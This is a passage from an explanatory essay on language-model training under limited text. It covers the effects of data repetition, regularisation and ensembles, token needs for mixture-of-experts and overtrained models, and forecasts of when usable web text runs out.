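A fixed corpus may also limit how much compute is useful. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted law predicts the lowest loss with a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs. Within their grid, more compute raised the predicted loss however they divided it between parameters and epochs. They caution that this limit depends on the training method, and other experiments suggest that better regularisation can raise it substantially.

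### Repeating some texts more than others

Developers seldom repeat a whole corpus equally and are more likely to repeat the parts they consider best, as the makers of K2-V2 did. *InfoLaw*, a 2026 scaling law by Liu and others, covers this case by modeling repetition and quality-weighted data mixtures together. Chai and Xiong test how much the harm from repetition depends on the text and on how developers repeat it.

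Chai and Xiong trained models with 59 million parameters separately on seven sources. Repetition helped on every source for at least four epochs, but by 16 epochs the loss on GitHub code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books hadn't risen at all. The more predictable the text, the fewer times it could generally be repeated before the loss rose. The result for code is inconvenient because code is scarce and valuable to developers. However, low loss isn't the only aim of training, and Chai and Xiong did not test whether the models wrote better programs.

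Stricter filtering doesn't seem to change how well web text tolerates repetition. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on FineWeb-Edu, they got a P of 0.0218, close to the 0.0231 for FineWeb. A developer who keeps only a tenth of a corpus is still limited by the smaller U, but the remaining text isn't unusually easy to overfit. Filtering and then repeating can still be worthwhile. Muennighoff and colleagues improved results on their language tasks by keeping the quarter of a corpus that a small language model predicted best and using it almost twice, but strict deduplication followed by four epochs didn't improve them.

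Repeating part of a corpus does less harm than the penalty for repeating all of it would suggest. Chai and Xiong trained models with 45 million parameters on new text mixed with a subset repeated up to 32 times, and the law for full repetition overestimated the harm about fourfold. In a related test with 20 training tokens per parameter, half of the training tokens came from repeated web text. Using that text twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte. Using it eight times raised the loss by 0.032 for a model with 45 million parameters and 0.022 for one with 1.2 billion.

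Repeating a small subset of the data too many times can still do serious damage. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hernandez and others in which repeating 0.1 per cent of the training data 100 times made a model significantly worse. Developers run this risk if they keep a small source's share constant as a corpus grows, because they have to repeat that source more often.

The order of the repeats matters too. When Chai and Xiong trained a model on each portion of the corpus several times in a row, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repeats across epochs. This effect is much larger than that of most other choices they tested, but it is easy to avoid.

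### Regularisation and ensembles

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With ordinary settings, more epochs eventually raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The largest models needed much stronger regularisation, which discourages overfitting. Their weight decay, one form of regularisation, had to be 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. When the team tuned weight decay, the learning rate and the number of epochs together, the loss fell steadily as the models grew.

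They then trained an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The models used the same text but had different random starting values and saw the documents in a different order. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average can be better than any single model's prediction. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a lower loss than the team predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

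| Training method | Lowest loss, tested or extrapolated | New text needed for the same loss with ordinary settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, best number of epochs | 3.75 | 1 times |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Ensemble, unlimited number and size of models | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinite compute. Of the models that Kim and colleagues trained, the best single model did as well as the baseline would with 2.09 times as much text, and the best ensemble, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as it would with 3.75 times as much. The baseline also used its text several times, so these gains come on top of those from ordinary repetition. The researchers found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to continue with larger datasets, although the trend is based on only four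 amounts of text.

By the team's rule for setting epochs, each of those five models would train for 16 epochs. The ensemble would take about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, around 11,000 times as much as a compute-optimal single pass over 200 million tokens. Such methods suit specialised fields with little text better than they suit a web corpus that already takes most of a developer's compute.

An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to run, but distillation, in which one model learns from the output of others, can reduce this. Kim and colleagues generated new text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a single model of 300 million parameters on this text and the original. It kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement. Even text from a single model of the same size helped. Here too, mixing synthetic text with the original improved the model instead of causing model collapse.

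Kim and colleagues got their most striking result by further training an existing model on mathematical text. An ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a model trained on 73 billion tokens with an earlier team's settings. They call this a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But part of the gain came from changing the batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model. That change alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens was trained without it. The comparison therefore exaggerates the benefit of reusing text.

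Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, looked for gains beyond those from strong weight decay. They gave a model each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and trained it to predict the next token in both. Hiding part of the context makes it harder for the model to rely on a memorised passage. With 100 million unique tokens, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, and smaller models gained less. The team estimates that, with 200 to 400 million tokens, the method helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

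The idea came from diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next one. Earlier work, including *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, had found that these models perform better than conventional ones when text is scarce. In a test by Xu and colleagues with ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and a conventional model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figures are upper bounds, so the second result is little evidence that the conventional model is better, but most of the diffusion model's original advantage seems to have come from poor regularisation of the conventional models.

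### Do these results apply to the largest models?

The main weakness of this research is its small scale. Most of the runs that repeated data used models with no more than about 2 billion parameters and around 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest training runs today use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over 10 million times as much. Muennighoff and colleagues' runs at 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP are an exception, but today's largest runs still use more than 10,000 times as much compute.

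Muennighoff and colleagues' model with 8.7 billion parameters provides one check on Lovelace and colleagues' simple penalty. For four epochs on 44 billion tokens, the formula gives 0.0231 × 3 × 8.7/44, or about 0.014. The observed increase in loss was 0.5 per cent, or about 0.011 if the loss was near the 2.15 that the corrected Chinchilla law predicts for a model of that size. The penalty therefore seems about right for a model much larger than those used to fit it. But when Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to a wide set of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, P came out at 0.0029, an eighth of their own value of 0.0231.

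This difference can reverse the advice for a large model. Suppose a developer trains a model of 750 billion parameters for four epochs on 3.75 trillion unique tokens, for a total of 15 trillion training tokens. With the constants from Lovelace and colleagues' own runs, the sum of the data term and the penalty is 0.025, up from 0.021 for a single epoch, so repetition would make the model worse. With the constants from Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the sum falls from 0.073 to 0.045, and four epochs are worth as much as one epoch on about 3.6 times as much unique text. Nobody has published a controlled test at a scale that could decide between the two sets of constants.

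The prediction is more reliable for a small model trained on a very large corpus. For a model with 8 billion parameters and the same 3.75 trillion tokens, four epochs would lower the data term by 0.009 and add a penalty of only about 0.0001, even with the higher value of P.

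## What does the answer change in projections of AI scaling?

Forecasts of AI progress often assume that training compute will keep growing several-fold a year. A shortage of text could slow this growth, depending on how much text the larger runs need and how much developers lose by training on less.

### How much text would larger runs need?

In a 2026 summary of its research, Epoch AI puts the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of that size needs

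D = √(20 × 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6) ≈ 41 × 10¹² tokens

or 41 trillion, for a model with 2 trillion parameters. A run with a hundred times the compute needs 410 trillion. The first amount is less than half of the roughly 100 trillion usable tokens in Google's index. The second is about four times that figure, and more than the effective stock of 300 trillion, which already allows for repeated use.

OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT until GPT-5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Another increase of that size would therefore need about ten times the text.

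These sums slightly overstate the demand because they treat all the compute as pretraining. Some of it goes to post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful assistant.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

The figure of 20 comes from dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Most leading developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which divide a large part of each layer into blocks called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training compute depends on these active parameters, so N in the formula C = 6ND now counts only them.

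Mixture-of-experts models need less compute than dense models to reach a given loss, but no less text. In experiments with up to 10²¹ FLOP, models that used about one parameter in 30 matched the loss of dense models with roughly a sixth of the compute and the same amount of text. Such a model has roughly a sixth as many active parameters as the dense model, so its compute-optimal ratio of tokens to active parameters is about six times as high. A developer who uses the saved compute for a larger run then needs √6, or about 2.4, times as much text as for a dense model with the same compute.

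In *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov expected natural text to run out around 2029 and called the problem a "data wall". In 2026, Nesov applied the sixfold increase to the ratio of 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had found for dense models while developing Llama 3, which gives 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 140 trillion tokens, and one with a hundred times the compute would need 1,400 trillion.

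The figure of 240 is very uncertain, because it is the product of two rough estimates and the experiments behind the sixfold increase were at least 500,000 times smaller than Grok 4's training run. But it is not outlandish, since DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter.

#### Overtraining

Developers who expect many users have a reason to train on more text per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, a dense model with 1 trillion parameters could match the 2-trillion-parameter model above if it had 2.8 times as much text. Training it would take 40 per cent more compute, but generating each token would take half as much. Assuming about two operations per parameter for each generated token, the smaller model uses less compute overall after generating around 100 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report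 that OpenAI was generating 100 billion words a day, or 125 billion tokens. At that rate, a company would reach 100 trillion tokens in a little over two years.

They also model which policy maximises profit. The best policy ranges from almost no overtraining to about a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. They consider fivefold overtraining reasonable. The table shows how many trillions of tokens of text each policy needs.

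| Model | Tokens per active parameter | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | 41 | 410 |
| Dense, overtrained fivefold | 100 | 91 | 910 |
| One parameter in 8 active | 120 | 100 | 1,000 |
| One parameter in 30 active | 240 | 140 | 1,400 |
| One in 30 active, overtrained fivefold | 1,200 | 320 | 3,200 |

The choice of model changes the demand for text by a factor of almost eight, which is close to the width of the published interval for the effective stock. A forecast that assumes dense, compute-optimal models could therefore greatly underestimate that demand.

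### When would the text run out?

Villalobos and colleagues project demand for training data in two ways. The first extrapolates the growth in dataset sizes across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024, which has a median of 2.4-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.0). At that rate, datasets would grow from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 to more than 1,000 trillion by the end of the decade. The second calculates dataset sizes from a projection of the largest training runs, using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The two projections agree until around 2030, when limits on chips, electricity and money begin to slow growth in the second.

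The forecast weights the two projections equally and compares the result with the effective stock. The median date at which a single run would use the whole stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032, which the paper's summary describes as an 80 per cent interval. A run in 2028 would use about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the same hundredfold increase over Grok 4 as in the table. With fivefold overtraining, the date is a year earlier, in 2027, and the run needs only about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With hundredfold overtraining, the stock would have run out in 2025.

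The median fits the more recent figures on compute. According to Epoch AI, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years, so one starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025 would be complete by mid-2028.

This also explains why large errors in the estimated stock of text change the date so little. Ten times as much text supports a hundred times the compute, so finding it would postpone the limit by only 2.9 years. A twofold error in the estimate moves the date by about ten months. Villalobos and colleagues similarly think private text would delay the limit by about a year and a half, even if developers could use all of it.

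A slowdown in compute growth would make more difference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs grew only that fast, a hundredfold increase would take five years, and the median date would move to around 2030.

Better training methods may reduce the effect of a text shortage. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with an interval of 1.3 to 6.3. If developers split the saving equally between model size and text, the text needed for the same result would fall by a factor of 1.6 each year. Larger training runs could still exhaust the stock, but some progress would be possible afterwards.

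### What could developers do with too little text?

A developer who runs out of new text can still spend more compute on a larger model. The corrected Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much less that compute helps than it would with unlimited text. Suppose the developer has a hundred times Grok 4's compute, builds a dense model and uses each token once. The starting point is the compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with an avoidable loss of 0.047. The last column gives the increase in compute that would have the same effect if text were unlimited.

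| Text available (trillion tokens) | Parameters (trillion) | Avoidable loss | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 | 20 | 0.021 | 100-fold |
| 100 | 83 | 0.023 | 60-fold |
| 41 | 200 | 0.027 | 23-fold |

Training on only a quarter of the ideal amount of text wastes about 40 per cent of the compute. The more serious problem may be that the model is four times larger than it would be with enough text, and so roughly four times as expensive to run. Even with no additional text, the first hundredfold increase in compute helps a great deal, but the next hundredfold increase would lower the avoidable loss by only about 15 per cent, compared with 56 per cent if the text grew too.

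Villalobos and colleagues did a similar calculation with the text fixed at 300 trillion tokens. Larger models could match the gains from another hundredfold increase in compute, but would need 100 to 1,000 times the compute. They estimate that progress could continue this way, at a slowing pace, for three to six years before a plateau.

Both calculations extrapolate the law to models thousands of times larger than those used to fit it. They also measure only loss, and a shortage of text may harm some abilities more than others. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* reports that scores on tests of memorised knowledge improve as developers add parameters, whereas reasoning depends on having the right number of tokens per parameter. A very large model trained on too little text could therefore recall more facts without reasoning much better.

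#### Nesov's calculation for 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Nesov considers combining larger models with repeated training data, using the example of a developer that has 180 trillion unique tokens and does a training run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times Grok 4's compute.

1. At 240 tokens per active parameter, the run would ideally use 4,500 trillion tokens and 19 trillion active parameters, out of about 560 trillion in total.
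2. The developer has 25 times less text than that.
3. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly, with a model five times larger and five epochs. The model has 93 trillion active parameters and about 2,800 trillion in total, and it trains on 5 × 180 = 900 trillion tokens.
4. The compute stays the same, because the model is five times larger and the number of training tokens is five times smaller than in the ideal run.

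Nesov considers 180 trillion tokens borderline reasonable if half of them come from sources other than text. The other 90 trillion would be text, which is close to the central estimate for the usable text in Google's index. A developer would therefore need nearly all the usable text in that index, and no open corpus contains close to that much.

In related yearly estimates, Nesov assumes 200 trillion unique tokens and expects a shortfall to begin in 2027. By 2031, the largest run would ideally use 15 times as many unique tokens as exist, but would instead use the available ones for about four epochs. The models also get very expensive, with Nesov suggesting a price of around $100 per million input tokens for the 93-trillion-parameter model on current chips, perhaps falling to $25 on later ones.

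The even split is the weakest step. It comes from experiments at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten orders of magnitude below the run in the example, as Nesov acknowledges. In Lovelace and colleagues' three tests near that scale, the best models were between 2.4 and 5.4 times the compute-optimal size and trained for three to five epochs, so an even split is a fair summary of small runs. But their formula suggests that it may not carry over to large ones. Its simple penalty for repetition would be

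0.0231 × 4 × 93/180 ≈ 0.048

while the corrected Chinchilla law puts the entire data term, after a single pass over 180 trillion tokens, at only 0.013. Repetition would then do far more harm than good. With the lower constant that Lovelace and colleagues got from Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, the penalty is 0.006, about as much as the four additional epochs would save. Neither constant comes from mixture-of-experts models. The calculation is a reasonable sketch of the sizes involved, but nobody knows whether the resulting model would be any better than one trained on the same text once.

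### How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Most warnings about a shortage of text have come too early. In the GPT-3 era, a commenter doubted that anyone could build comparably good datasets 10 or 100 times as large as GPT-3's. The commenter was wrong about the tenfold increase. TxT360 has 4.4 trillion tokens of distinct English web text, about 18 times the unique text that GPT-3 trained on. A hundredfold increase would be about 24 trillion tokens, which developers have reached only by including other languages, duplicates or synthetic text.

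In 2022, nostalgebraist argued in *chinchilla's wild implications* that high-quality text would soon become a bottleneck. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinchilla.

Epoch published its first forecast the same year. O'Brien (2024) reports in *The AI gold rush is hitting a ‘bottleneck’ that could spell disaster* that Epoch expected high-quality text to run out by 2026, while Villalobos and colleagues give the date as 2024 in their later summary. On either date, the forecast was roughly right about demand but underestimated supply. In 2024, Llama 3 was trained on more than the estimated stock of 10 trillion tokens, but developers still had plenty of text because filtered web pages were better than expected.

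It is too soon to judge the 2024 revision. Growing 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens, training sets would reach 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Qwen3 exceeded the 2025 projection with 36 trillion training tokens, but GLM-5 used only half the projected amount in 2026. In the scenario with hundredfold overtraining, developers would exhaust the stock of 300 trillion tokens in 2025. No developer is known to have used close to that many that year, though undisclosed runs may be larger.

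Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more cautious in 2023. Villalobos and colleagues report that he estimated a 10 per cent chance that a lack of data would cause scaling to stagnate. Scaling has not visibly stagnated so far, as his estimate would lead us to expect, but one outcome can't show whether 10 per cent was right.

#### "Peak data"

Some prominent developers have claimed that AI has already reached the limit of its training data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2024 that the world had reached "peak data". Elon Musk said a few weeks later that AI training had used up the sum of human knowledge "basically last year", according to TRT World. He saw synthetic text as the only way to add more, but worried about how to tell a model's true answers from its invented ones. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* rejects both men's claims as the wrong way to think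 about the problem.

Taken literally, Musk's claim is false, because many of the world's books have never been scanned and developers can't access most private writing. The narrower claim that the easiest source was nearly exhausted is more defensible, because developers had already drawn on nearly all of Common Crawl's snapshots by then. Qwen3, which had a larger training set, came out in 2025, after both statements. But part of that growth came from PDFs and synthetic text, which fits the narrower claim.

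Others doubt that the limit matters as much as its timing suggests. Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto said that developers don't necessarily need ever larger models and could train specialised ones. But Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch researcher, told O'Brien that there was "a serious bottleneck" because developers could no longer scale models efficiently without more data. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that his company experimented with large amounts of synthetic text, but that it would be strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in.

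### Has a lack of text slowed progress?

Models have continued to improve since Sutskever's and Musk's statements, so a shortage of text has not stopped progress. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. In September 2026, the index listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. But these scores don't show how much faster models would have improved with more text, especially if developers were improving them by other means.

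GPT-5 is the clearest example of such a change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found better ways to use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that leads to good answers. According to Epoch's rough estimate, these methods could match a model's earlier performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. By the rule of 20, a model pretrained with a tenth of the compute needs about a third of the text, so the change reduced the demand for text, whatever its cause.

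#### Cost, chips or text?

Epoch attributes the change mostly to economics. More post-training offered better returns, and OpenAI was under pressure to release a strong model quickly. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments, more time and more specialised training problems. Epoch mentions a shortage of pretraining text only as a possible obstacle to later growth.

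Chip supply also limited the size of training runs. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly what GPT-5 would have needed to continue the trend, would have taken at least 200,000 chips and probably more. OpenAI would have had to use around half of its chips for three months, leaving too few for its users and its experiments. Epoch concludes from press reports that experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

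The best evidence for a lack of text comes from the people who trained GPT-4.5. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for AI developers, quotes the team as saying "we're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce" and takes this to mean that high-quality data has become the main limit. The two accounts can both be true, since a company could have enough chips to outgrow its supply of good text and still be unable to spare them for a single run. But the quote doesn't show how much text OpenAI had, and the conclusion about data is Weights & Biases' own interpretation.

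The explanations lead to different predictions. If chips and cost were the main obstacles, pretraining runs should grow again as new data centres open. If text were the main obstacle, developers with spare chips would instead use them to train larger models and to train on repeated and synthetic text. You expects the next pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2027, whereas Nesov estimates from companies' chip capacity that the largest models of 2026 had already used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At 120 tokens per active parameter, Nesov's figure implies about 160 trillion training tokens. If that is right, some developers may already need more text than the indexed web can supply in a single pass.

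Other limits could slow scaling before text runs out. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that moving data between chips will start to restrict training beyond 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is below the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP at which dense models would exhaust the effective stock of text. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warns that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. More text may therefore do little to raise projections of scaling if these other limits remain.

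#### What undisclosed datasets hide

A direct test would compare how much models improve with more text and with more compute. For many leading models, outsiders don't know how much of either was used. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. These estimates are useful for a rough ranking, but they can't show whether compute has become less effective, because they assume the relationship between compute and scores that the test would have to measure.

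A published count of training tokens can include repeats and synthetic text, so a higher count would not by itself show that the supply of human-written text is still growing. If the increase came from repeats or synthetic text, that supply may already have run short.
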